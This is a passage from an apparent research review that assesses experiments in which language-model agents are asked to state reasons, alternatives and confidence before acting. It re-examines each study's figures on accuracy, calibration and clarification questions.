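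Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use or not use a method for listing alternatives, on a task for which the researchers could calculate the right probabilities. Analysts trained in the method didn't follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for one's preferred hypothesis, was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. One experiment with 50 people can't rule out a benefit on other tasks, but it shows that a sensible method can fail when used by the professionals it was designed for.

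### Predictions for language models

If models respond as people do, asking for specific reasons against an action should reduce overconfidence more than asking for a general explanation. The reduction could come from more correct answers as well as lower confidence. Plausible alternatives should help more than token ones, and models reporting after the action would often defend whatever action appears in the history. A few tests designed for people can be given to models almost unchanged, such as Wason's rule-discovery task, in which people tend to test only examples that fit their first guess.

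These findings may not apply to AI models, mainly because psychologists explain many of the effects by processes that models may lack. A person who struggles to think of a tenth alternative feels the difficulty, and a person who must face an audience may fear embarrassment. A model may do neither, but it could still reproduce the resulting behaviour because it was trained on human writing. A model could also reach a similar result in another way. If it fills ten fields with weak alternatives, it then generates its next action from text in which the original choice looks good by comparison.

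The photograph experiment transfers especially poorly to AI agents. Participants had seen both faces and could remember which one they preferred. If a harness replaces both an agent's action and the reasoning that led to it, the prompt contains no trace of the original choice, so a failure to notice the change is much weaker evidence about the model than it is about a person. The comparison is fairer if the original reasoning stays in the prompt, where the model can check the action against it.

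Other differences could make the request more useful to agents. Koriat and colleagues' participants couldn't look anything up, so a doubt about the Sabines could only change their answer or lower their confidence. An agent can often look for the missing fact before it acts.

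## Experiments that ask AI models for reasons or alternatives before they answer

If an agent does better or worse when it has to state reasons, concerns and alternatives together, nobody can tell which of them caused the change. Other researchers have asked models for only reasons or only alternatives, usually before the models answer or act.

### Reasons before each action

In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a prompt format with worked examples that alternate short thoughts with actions. The model then continued in the same style on a new task. One of their tests was ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of a household, where an agent might have to find a spray bottle and put it on the toilet. A thought in the examples might list likely places for the bottle, or note that the agent had found it and should now pick it up. Google's PaLM model completed 71% of the household tasks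 with these examples and 45% with examples that contained only actions. On WebShop, another of the tests, it completed 40% of tasks with thoughts in the examples and 30% without them.

In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether the thoughts caused this improvement. They repeated the experiment with newer models and changed one feature of the examples at a time. To test timing, they combined all the thoughts in an example into one long thought at the start. To test content, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo that contained no information about the task, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. They also used examples from a different type of household task than the one the agent had to do, such as heating food when the agent only had to put an object somewhere. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld tasks that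 each model completed.

| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | All thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | ReAct, examples of a different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

Thoughts between actions helped two of these models and hurt the other two, GPT-4 severely. Three of the four did better when the thoughts came all at once. The choice of examples had by far the largest and most consistent effect. When both examples showed a different type of task, no model completed more than 7% of the tasks, even though the different types take place in the same household and share most of their actions. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models mainly imitated examples that closely resembled the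 new task and that the thoughts contributed little.

Claude Opus fits this conclusion less well. The placebo cut its success from 57% to 30%, which is unlikely to be chance even with only 60 tasks, so the content of its thoughts seems to have mattered. The WebShop results don't show whether it did, because no model completed more than 8% of purchases with any prompt. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that the shopping requests, which they drew at random, no longer resembled the examples. They also found that in ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 Instruct followed 40% of its thoughts with an action that the simulator didn't allow, and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 80%.

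All these models are old, and they learned to write thoughts from examples, whereas a developer can tell a current agent to explain itself. The placebo is still a useful control. If an agent does better when it has to justify its actions, comparing it with a version that writes irrelevant text of the same length would show whether the reasons helped or just the extra text.

### Models that already reason

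A request for reasons can't add much if the model would have reasoned anyway. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave 29 open-weight models questions in maths, logic and language under three conditions. In the first, the prompt told the model to think step by step before answering. In the second, it asked for only the final answer. In the third, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason.

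Models often ignored the request to give only the answer. They wrote more than 16 tokens in 43% of their replies on each of two maths tests, and in 32% on a test of logic and language. Some of these long replies only restated the question, but between 44% and 68% of them, depending on the test, included at least one step of reasoning. Even when the prompt told models never to include any working, about a third of the replies were long.

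This unrequested reasoning produced much of the accuracy gain that comes from asking for reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, when models were asked for only the answer but replied at length, they were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the same models were right 17.7% of the time when they had no room to reason and 46.9% when told to think step by step.

The measured benefit of asking for reasoning therefore depends heavily on the comparison. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode switched off, did 16.0 points better on MATH-500 with step-by-step reasoning than with forced short answers. Compared with its replies to a polite request for the answer alone, it did only 2.7 points better. It had answered at length 79% of the time, despite the request. If long replies get the full benefit of reasoning and short ones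 get none, asking for reasoning can only help with the remaining 21%:

gain from asking ≈ (1 − share of long replies) × gain from reasoning = 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points

That is close to the 2.7 points they measured. The formula was less accurate on some other tests and failed on HotpotQA, where models combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Step-by-step reasoning barely helped there, with a median gain of 0.7 points.

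A developer deciding whether to request reasons should usually expect the smaller gain, because most agents can already write before they act, and several leading developers no longer let users turn off their models' reasoning. The larger figure is relevant when a harness accepts only an action, because a field for reasons placed before the action is then the model's only space to reason. Examples without reasoning can also lead a model to leave it out. When Ariel and colleagues showed models five grade-school maths questions with only the answers, the share of long replies fell from 44% to 4%. In the ReAct experiments, models that saw examples without thoughts didn't write any either.

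Choosing a button in an online store also takes less calculation than solving a competition problem, so even the smaller figure may be too high for many of an agent's steps.

### A medical model that did worse

Asking for reasoning can also lower accuracy. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, gave 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams to MedGemma-4B, a small model that Google specialised for medicine. The model got 47.6% right when asked for just a letter and 41.9% when asked to think step by step. In one case it correctly identified organophosphate poisoning and atropine as the antidote, but then continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

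Part of the fall may come from how the researchers collected the answers. They cut off replies at 256 tokens, and a program recorded the first valid letter in each. In one published example, the model discusses option A and is cut off while discussing option B, so the program records its answer as A. Across all questions, A made up 45.9% of the direct answers and 52.3% of the step-by-step ones, although it was the correct answer to only 32.2% of the questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan point out that the program failed to find a letter in only 2.1% of step-by-step replies, but a letter found in an unfinished reply may not be the model's answer. Their question-by-question counts also imply accuracies of 54% and 48% instead of 47.6% and 41.9%, though the difference is still 5.7 points.

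Two other results from the same experiment suggest that reasoning wasn't the only problem. When the prompt included three solved examples, asking for step-by-step thinking raised accuracy from 35.7% to 40.8%. And when the researchers removed the instructions and left only the question and its options, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.0% without any request to reason. MedGemma-4B seems sensitive to almost any change in the prompt. The researchers didn't run this comparison on the larger MedGemma-27B, so the result is a good reason to test a prompt on the model that will use it, but little evidence about stronger models.

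### Testing a guess against its opposite

The best evidence for asking models about alternatives comes from a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. They could propose other triples, hear whether each one fitted, and announce the rule when they thought they knew it. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" might test 8, 10, 12. That triple fits both the guess and the real rule, so testing it can't show that the guess is wrong.

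Only six of Wason's 29 participants announced the correct rule on their first try. Those six had run an average of 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, turned the task into a game for language models. The model sees a triple that fits the hidden rule and guesses the rule. In each of 45 rounds, it then proposes a triple, learns whether it fits and guesses again. Each starting triple fits four rules in the researchers' collection, so the model has to test triples to find out which rule applies. Each model played 80 games, and another model judged whether any of its guesses matched the rule.

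In one example, the starting triple is 12, −36, −36 and the rule is that all three numbers are even. The model guesses that the last two numbers must be equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, is told that both fit, and keeps its guess. Testing 2, 4, 6 would have exposed the mistake, because that triple fits the rule even though its last two numbers differ.

The researchers adapted two remedies from experiments on people. The think-in-opposites prompt tells the model to pick a feature of an earlier triple, construct a triple with the opposite feature and test whether it still fits the hidden rule. The dual-goal prompt describes two kinds of triples, called DAX and MED, and asks for the rule behind each. MED triples are the ones that break the hidden rule, but naming them gives the model a second rule to look for. After each test, the model is told "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no.

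Jhaveri and colleagues report that these prompts raised the average discovery rate from 42% to 56%. They count eleven models, but this includes three Qwen3 models twice, once with thinking mode and once without. In thinking mode, a model writes a reasoning trace before each reply. The reported averages match the results of only the six models that ran in this mode. The table gives averages calculated from the individual results.

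| Models | Ordinary prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with thinking mode | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without thinking mode | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| All eleven | 32% | 41% | 37% |

Both prompts helped every model that ran in thinking mode. Qwen3-8B improved the most in relative terms, with its success rate rising from 21% to 40% under the dual-goal prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, already the best at 73%, reached 78% with either prompt. Without thinking mode, the dual-goal prompt cut Qwen3-14B's success rate from 23% to 13% and Qwen3-32B's from 33% to 10%. All of Qwen3-32B's remaining successes came from its first guess, before it had tested anything. Keeping track of two rules may be too hard for a model that can't work through them before it answers.

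The reason the prompts helped is less clear. Jhaveri and colleagues attribute the benefit to reduced confirmation bias, since the ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests rose in 18 of 22 comparisons, and models with higher ratios tended to find more rules. However, thinking in opposites raised QwQ-32B's success rate from 50% to 59% while its ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. Qwen3-32B also found more rules with thinking mode than without it (41% against 33%), although its ratio was much lower (0.14 against 0.50). Longer reasoning might explain part of the gain. With the dual-goal prompt, Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as many tokens per turn in thinking mode. But QwQ-32B wrote less when thinking in opposites and still improved.

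These prompts change what the model does as well as what it says. When the model proposes an opposite triple, the game's response can refute its guess. An agent that mentions an alternative in a report but then clicks the same button learns nothing new. The shopping agent would be testing its guess in a comparable way if, before paying, it looked for evidence that the $34 card holder has fewer than twelve slots.

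Looking for contradictions works well in this game because the hidden rules are generally broader than the models' guesses, but it isn't always the best strategy. When the rule is narrower than the guess, testing a triple that fits the guess can expose the error. Suppose the starting triple is 97, 67, 37, the model guesses "all odd", and the rule is "all prime". If the model tests 9, 15, 21, which fits its guess, it learns that the triple doesn't fit the rule.

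The benefit did extend to a second game, in which models had to work out which objects switch on a machine. Thinking in opposites raised average success from 52% to 62% for five models with thinking mode, but made almost no difference on average for four without it. Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on its own replies to the think-in-opposites prompt in the number game, so that it would behave that way without the prompt. They tested it on problems from the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, and allowed up to five more attempts at each problem it got wrong. The trained model eventually solved 60% of the problems, and the original solved 33%. The larger Qwen3-32B improved by less, and its gain could be due to chance.

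### Considering alternatives without testing them

Stanford chemists Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained Resonance-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B, to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. After each of three stages of training, they told it to consider at least two plausible products before finalising its answer and to check whether any earlier inference could be wrong. The model had no way to test the alternatives. They ran each test on 5,000 reactions, with eight attempts at each. Compared with the ordinary prompt, accuracy changed by +0.14, −0.69 and −0.46 points.

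The instruction affected the model's language more than its candidate molecules. After the first stage of training, the model used phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" 2.4 times as often, but the share of reasoning traces containing at least two different new molecules in chemical notation stayed at about 8%. The model may have described some alternatives in words, but it rarely wrote out a second product to compare with the first.

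The training probably contributed to this. Resonance-8B learned from reasoning traces written by another model, Kimi K3, which could see the correct product as it wrote and so had little to reconsider. Only 11% of those traces contained such phrases, whereas the original Qwen3-8B used them in every trace. A model with more practice at revising its work might respond better. Aneesh and colleagues didn't try the instruction on their stronger 27-billion-parameter model.

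A general prompt to reconsider was more successful in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, where d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. After the model answered a question, they asked it again with an added sentence telling it to reconsider and think step by step. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% in maths but by only 0.45 points in crosswords, and the model solved almost none of the sliding-block puzzles either way. The main comparison is with the first attempt rather than a second attempt under a different prompt, so it doesn't establish how much the wording of the added sentence mattered.

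When the model changed its approach partway through a maths problem without being prompted, it was right 14% of the time, compared with 33% when it kept the same approach. Harder problems may prompt more changes of approach, but a difference of about 8 percentage points remained when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problems.

### Correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones

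Whether reconsidering pays off depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that it fixes and b the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × f − a × b

In the maths experiment, the prompt to reconsider corrected about 23% of the model's wrong answers and made about 23% of its right answers wrong. Accuracy still rose, because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. A model that started at 80% accuracy and changed its answers at the same rates would lose about 14 percentage points. A more accurate model would probably have better rates, but it would need them for the prompt to improve its accuracy.

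Aneesh and colleagues measured these rates for Resonance-8B by telling it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. After the last stage of training, the model's first answers were right 41.6% of the time. When told it was wrong, it abandoned 32% of its right answers and fixed only 6% of its wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by almost 10 points. When neutrally asked to review its work and keep or change the answer, it abandoned 3.6% of its right answers and fixed 1.8% of its wrong ones, so accuracy hardly changed. If an agent is usually right, telling it that it made a mistake is therefore riskier than asking it to review its choice and keep or change it.

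A developer can also ask a model to reconsider only when there is reason to doubt its first answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro calculated how uncertain the model was about each word in its first answer. The prompt helped more on the most uncertain fifth of answers than on the rest. However, they calculated this uncertainty from the model's internal probabilities, not from doubts it reported.

### Choosing between alternatives by a rule

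Models can often produce a better answer than the one they give. Aneesh and colleagues had Resonance-8B attempt each reaction nine times. After the first stage of training, a single attempt was right 28.7% of the time, but at least one of the nine was right for 63.8% of reactions. When a program picked the most common of the nine answers, accuracy rose 17 points to 46.1%, whereas instructing the model to consider alternatives had produced no gain.

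Voting also helped MedGemma-4B, whose answers depended strongly on the order of the options. When Sadanandan and Behzadan asked it 1,000 questions with the options in four different orders and took the majority answer, accuracy was 49.0%, compared with an average of 45.1% for a single order. But each vote requires another full answer, and voting fails when most attempts share the same mistake. For reactions that form a ring containing different kinds of atoms, Resonance-8B almost never found the right product in nine attempts.

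Other systems score the alternatives instead of counting votes. *DeLLMa* (2024) describes a method based on decision theory in which the model lists the unknown conditions that affect a decision, estimates how likely they are and compares possible outcomes. A program then converts the comparisons into numerical values and selects the action with the highest expected value. The Planner-Composer-Evaluator, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, organises the assumptions in an agent's reasoning into a tree whose branches end in actions. It scores each branch by how likely its assumptions are, how far the action would advance the goal and the resources it would use.

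*Devil's Advocate: Anticipatory Reflection for LLM Agents* (2024) describes an agent that considers how an action might fail and prepares an alternative before acting. If the result doesn't serve the current goal, the agent goes back and tries the alternative. This method suits actions the agent can reverse, such as opening a page, better than actions like paying for an order.

A calculation for the card holder shows how scoring can change a choice. Suppose a suitable holder is worth 10 points at $34 or 9 at $39, and an unsuitable one is worth −5 because the customer must return it. The agent is sure the $39 holder is suitable and gives the $34 one a 60% chance of holding twelve cards. It could also read the reviews first, which would subtract 0.3 points. Assume the reviews always settle whether the $34 holder fits twelve cards, so the agent can then buy the better holder.

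| Action | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Buy the $34 holder now | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.0 |
| Buy the $39 holder now | 9.0 |
| Read the reviews, then choose | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 − 0.3 = 9.3 |

In the sample report, the agent listed all three options but chose the worst. A program that compared the scores would have had it read the reviews first. But the result depends on estimates the agent must supply. If it gave the $34 holder only a 20% chance, reading the reviews would score 8.9 points and it should buy the $39 one immediately. If it were wrongly 98% sure of the $34 holder, buying that one immediately would have the highest score, 9.7.

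### When alternatives helped

The successful methods all gave the model or a program a basis for choosing among alternatives. In the number game, the basis was the result of a test the model had chosen. For the chemistry and medical questions, it was agreement between separate attempts. Telling Resonance-8B to consider alternatives gave it neither new information nor a rule for choosing.

The wording of the request may matter too, as it did in Koriat and colleagues' experiments on people. "Construct a triple with the opposite feature" specifies how to produce an alternative, whereas "consider at least two plausible products" leaves that to the model. Letting the model reason before it answers also seems important, since the dual-goal prompt consistently helped only models with thinking mode.

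None of these experiments varies only one condition. The number game and the chemistry task differ in subject, training and wording, and in whether the model could run tests. A cleaner comparison would test the same agent on two versions of the request, one asking it only to list alternatives and the other also requiring it to check the strongest before acting. Zhang and colleagues' instruction is closer to the list-only version because it doesn't require the agent to investigate any alternative.

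## Experiments with the full request at every step

Zhang and colleagues asked agents for the whole report at every step of a task, as did Matsnev. Zhang and colleagues found that success rose substantially when low confidence made the agent think again, but hardly at all when the agent only kept its reports. Matsnev found that average success fell slightly as agents had to report more, but the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

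### Turning a stated doubt into a new action

In Zhang and colleagues' full system, the harness holds back any action with low stated confidence and tells the agent to address its own concerns. The model answers three times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ, and can revise each answer over up to three rounds if its confidence stays low. The harness then scores every action that appears in the answers:

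score of an action = (sum of the confidence scores in the answers that chose it) ÷ (number of answers)

Suppose the shopping agent proposes to buy the $34 card holder with a confidence of 0.7. When it reconsiders, it gives three answers. Two are to open the reviews, with confidence scores of 0.8 and 0.7, and one is to buy the holder anyway, with 0.95. Opening the reviews scores (0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 3 = 0.50 and buying scores 0.95 ÷ 3 = 0.32, so the agent opens the reviews, even though its most confident answer was to buy.

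The harness carries out the winning action and stores it in the agent's history with the new confidence score and explanation. In some experiments, the agent normally saw only its last five steps. If the agent's confidence was still too low after it reconsidered, the harness gave it the full history and let it reconsider once more.

### Where the improvement came from

Zhang and colleagues also tested the parts of this system separately. The table gives the share of 140 tasks that the agent completed in the simulated household (ALFWorld) and the simulated store (WebShop).

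| Setup | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent (ReAct) | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reports kept in the history | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reconsidering at low confidence, reports not kept | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Full system: reconsidering and reports kept | 74.3% | 42.9% |
| Checking every action, no stated concerns | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Six attempts at every step and a majority vote | 69.5% | 37.1% |

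Keeping the reports added three successes in 140 runs on each benchmark, raising the total from 89 to 92 in ALFWorld and from 41 to 44 on WebShop. This gain of 2.1 percentage points is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is 5 or 6 points. The full system added 15 successes in ALFWorld and 19 on WebShop. Most of these came from reconsidering, which added 13 on each benchmark even when the harness discarded the reports afterwards.

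In ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues' system completed 20 tasks that ReAct failed and failed five that ReAct completed, a net gain of 15. If reconsidering made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. They write that their system corrects 14.3% of ReAct's failures and spoils 3.6% of its successes, but those percentages are shares of all 140 tasks. The system corrected 20 of 51 failures, or 39%, and spoiled 5 of 89 successes, or 6%. At those rates, reconsidering would produce no net gain for an agent that already completed about 87% of its tasks.

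It is less clear that the stated concerns caused the improvement. The agent that voted on six attempts at every step used no stated concerns, yet it scored only 3.4 points lower in ALFWorld and 1.5 points lower on WebShop than the agent that reconsidered without keeping its reports. Either difference could be due to chance. The reports may still have saved computing time, since the reconsidering agent made extra attempts only when its confidence was low. The agent that checked every action without stated concerns improved less, but it checked each action only once, while the reconsidering agent could write up to nine answers.

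A fairer comparison would trigger reconsideration at the same steps and allow the same number of answers, but replace the agent's written concerns with a general instruction to think again. If the success rate stayed the same, the confidence score would be useful for choosing when to reconsider, and the written concerns would add nothing.

Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to 100 open-ended research tasks, where a planning agent divides a topic into questions for other agents to investigate. The planner reported its confidence before any searches began and reconsidered its plan if that confidence was low. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reports' overall quality score rose from 50.62 to 51.97 out of 100. The insight score rose by 2.4 points, and the comprehensiveness score fell by 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the reports, which may have biased the scores.

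### Confidence in wrong plans, and the cost

Reconsidering almost always made the agent more confident. With the full history and the default threshold of 0.85, confidence rose in 95.7% of cases, from an average of 0.74 to 0.84. The rise was often larger in runs that failed than in those that succeeded. Zhang and colleagues use the term "delusional confirmation" for the worst cases, in which the agent becomes very confident in a wrong plan.

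The method encourages this because it sends low-confidence answers back for revision and gives high-confidence answers more weight in the vote, whether or not they are right. A higher confidence score after reconsidering is therefore weak evidence that the plan has improved.

The method probably takes more computation than the published figures suggest. With the full history and the default threshold, the agent took 2,814 steps over the 140 tasks and reconsidered at 999 of those steps (35.5%). Zhang and colleagues list 1,000 model calls for this setup, so they seem to have counted each reconsideration as one call. If each reconsideration produced at least three answers, the model wrote about 3,000 answers in addition to its 2,814 original proposals, which roughly doubles the number of calls.

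Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 more than doubled the number of reconsiderations, to 2,097, because the agent gave many of its actions scores in that range. The agent completed 129 tasks at 0.90, compared with 123 at 0.85. At 0.95 it reconsidered even more often and completed 126.

Shorter runs offset some of this overhead. On the ALFWorld tasks that both agents completed, the full system averaged 13.7 steps and ReAct averaged 16.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent with high confidence recognises sooner that it has finished.

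### Asking for more and more

Matsnev compared three ways of handling the agent's reports, without resampling doubtful actions. The harness deleted each report, kept it in the history, or kept it and also had the agent rate how underspecified the request was. The five models were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B.

Each model worked on WebShop, ALFWorld and REAL, which consists of tasks on simulated copies of 11 websites. Matsnev also made new versions of WebShop and ALFWorld in which half the requests were vague. A request for a black leather card holder might become one for a card holder, and "put a mug in the cabinet" might become "put a mug somewhere".

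Average success over all models and benchmarks was 28.6% with the report deleted, 27.8% with it kept and 27.0% with the rating added. The table gives the averages for each model, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Report deleted | Report kept | Report kept, request rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 36 | 41 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 32 | 28 | 26 |
| GLM-4.7 | 36 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20 | 17 | 19 |
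| GPT-OSS-120B | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Only DeepSeek's performance declined steadily. GPT-5.1 did best when the report was kept. Its success rate rose from 31.9% to 41.8% on WebShop and from 57.5% to 68.5% on ALFWorld. GLM-4.7 did best when it also had to rate the request.

The overall averages are also imprecise. Matsnev planned 100 tasks for each combination of model, benchmark and setup, but some results must come from fewer. For example, GPT-5.1's two ALFWorld results are consistent with 42 and 50 successes out of 73 tasks. With samples of this size, each overall average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so differences of 0.8 and 1.6 points are weak evidence of a decline.

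### Capability dilution

Matsnev attributes the decline to "capability dilution", the idea that a model can do only a limited amount of reasoning at each step, so every extra thing it must report leaves less for the task. In some runs that failed only after the rating was added, the agent wrote at length about whether the request was vague and then gave a perfunctory reason for its action. These examples make the explanation plausible, but they all come from runs that got worse. GLM-4.7 improved on average with the same prompt, and its improved runs might show the rating helping.

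Matsnev also argues that dilution mainly affects difficult benchmarks, because success fell on WebShop and REAL but not in ALFWorld. The figures behind this argument are for GPT-5.1 alone. Averaged over all five models, the pattern is different:

| Benchmark | Report deleted | Report kept | Report kept, request rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| ALFWorld | 61 | 56 | 56 |
| REAL | 11 | 15 | 13 |
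| WebShop, half the requests vague | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| ALFWorld, half the requests vague | 41 | 41 | 37 |

Between the first and second setups, success fell most on ALFWorld, the easiest benchmark, and rose on REAL, the hardest of the three standard benchmarks. This is closer to the earlier prediction that reports should do most harm where agents have few errors to correct, but with so few runs neither pattern is reliable.

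The overall average is lower with the rating added than with the report kept only because of one odd result. On the ALFWorld version with vague requests, DeepSeek's success was 56.0% with the report kept and 22.9% with the rating added. Without that result, the overall averages would be about 26.6% and 27.2%. Another odd result makes the other setups look better by comparison, because it lowers the average with the report deleted. GLM-4.7 completed no REAL tasks in that setup, compared with 22.4% when the harness kept the report.

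The rule that the agent must ask for clarification when its rating reaches 0.5 probably contributed more to DeepSeek's drop in success than the length of the report did. DeepSeek asked in 39 of 42 tasks with vague requests, but also in 27 of 41 tasks with complete requests, where asking could not help. Its success rate rose to 34.8% when Matsnev raised the threshold to 0.75, and fell to 13.8% at a threshold of 0.25. The agent had to write the same report each time, so the amount of reporting can't explain those differences, but it might explain why success stayed below 56.0% even at the highest threshold.

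Matsnev attributes the whole difference between the last two setups to the longer prompt, but the rule about asking also changes what the agent does, as well as what it writes. To test for dilution, an experiment would need to add a report of the same length that never changes the action, and measure whether the agent reasons less about the task.

### Doubt about the action and doubt about the request

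The rating was much better at its intended purpose, which was to make agents ask about vague requests. Matsnev measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that concerned vague requests) and recall (the share of vague requests that it asked about):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the shopping tasks, the average F1 was 0.18 with the report deleted, 0.21 with the report kept and 0.46 with the rating. On the household tasks, the scores were 0.39, 0.50 and 0.68. The rating gave the best score for every model on the shopping tasks and for four of the five on the household tasks.

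A simple baseline for these scores is an agent that asks for clarification every time. Half the requests are vague, so it would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The rating did no better than this baseline on the household tasks and did worse on the shopping tasks. Always asking would annoy customers, but F1 doesn't penalise it much.

DeepSeek's results on the shopping tasks show what the rating changed:

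| Setup | Asked about vague requests | Asked about complete requests |
|---|---|---|
| Report deleted | 5 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Report kept | 9 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
| Report kept, request rated | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Without the rating, DeepSeek asked mostly about complete requests rather than vague ones. This is possibly because almost any card holder satisfies a request for "a card holder", whereas an agent that can't find one with every feature on a long list may conclude that the problem is in the request. With the rating, the number of vague requests it asked about rose sevenfold, while the number of complete ones hardly fell.

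Matsnev credits the improvement to separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action. But the new prompt also defines the points on the scale and includes instructions to be meticulous about missing preferences and to ask the user when the score is above the threshold. The other prompts' only instruction about clarification is to seek it if the goal is ambiguous. Some of the improvement might therefore remain if a developer kept the detailed instructions and dropped the numerical score.

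The rating may also help predict failure. Higher ratings mean more doubt, so a useful rating would have a low AUROC for predicting success. Matsnev instead concludes from the usually low AUROC that the rating predicts success poorly. For GPT-5.1 on the shopping tasks with vague requests, the average rating over a run has an AUROC of 0.13. Reversing the scale gives 0.87, although GPT-5.1 succeeded so rarely on these tasks that the estimate is rough.

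### Long runs and low combined confidence

A developer can score a whole run by multiplying the confidence scores from all its steps. Zhang and colleagues reason that if each score is the probability that a step is right, the product estimates the probability that every step is right. In Matsnev's ALFWorld runs with GPT-5.1, this product predicted success very well, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96 depending on the setup.

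Matsnev then replaced every confidence score with a random number between 0 and 1 and multiplied those. In a second check, Matsnev ignored confidence and scored each run as 1 divided by its number of steps. The table gives the AUROC of each method for GPT-5.1 with the report deleted.

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Random numbers | 1 ÷ number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
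| WebShop | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| REAL | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The random numbers predicted success because failed ALFWorld runs were longer. An agent that finds the mug and puts it away can stop, whereas one that can't find it keeps looking. Multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product, so a long run tends to get a low score even if the agent reports high confidence at every step. Ten steps at a confidence of 0.9 give a product of 0.35, and forty give 0.015.

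Matsnev actually defines the combined score as a geometric mean, which takes the root of the product to adjust for the number of steps. Both runs in the example would then score 0.9. For random numbers, the score would average about 0.39 over ten steps and 0.37 over fifty, too small a difference to predict failure so well. The published results fit the plain product. In ALFWorld, the random scores have an ECE of 0.565 and the agent succeeded 57.5% of the time, which makes sense only if nearly all the scores were close to zero. The warning about run length therefore applies to multiplying scores, and taking the root should remove most of the problem.

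Hathidara (2026) found the same problem in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* when judging confidence scores one step at a time. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. A predictor that knew only the step's position in the run and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC of 0.79 in ALFWorld, 0.86 in the text adventure TextWorld and 0.80 on WebShop. The agent's stated confidence, before any special training, had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58. A confidence score from late in a run should therefore at least predict better than the step number before anyone treats it as evidence of self-knowledge.

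### Why the studies disagree about calibration

Zhang and colleagues report that keeping the reports improves calibration. But Matsnev found overconfidence in every setup, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66 for GPT-5.1. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through coding tasks. The disagreement is easier to understand when the same measure is compared on the same benchmark, so the table gives the ECE of the last confidence score in each WebShop run.

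| Study and model | Ordinary agent or report deleted | Report kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.335 | 0.185 |
| Matsnev, GPT-5.1 | 0.484 | 0.256 |
| Matsnev, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.451 | 0.583 |
| Matsnev, GLM-4.7 | 0.459 | 0.448 |
| Matsnev, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.523 | 0.562 |
| Matsnev, GPT-OSS-120B | 0.696 | 0.769 |

Keeping the report reduced GPT-5.1's ECE by almost half, much as Zhang and colleagues found. It made little difference for GLM-4.7 and raised the ECE of the other three models, so the average ECE over Matsnev's five models stayed at 0.52.

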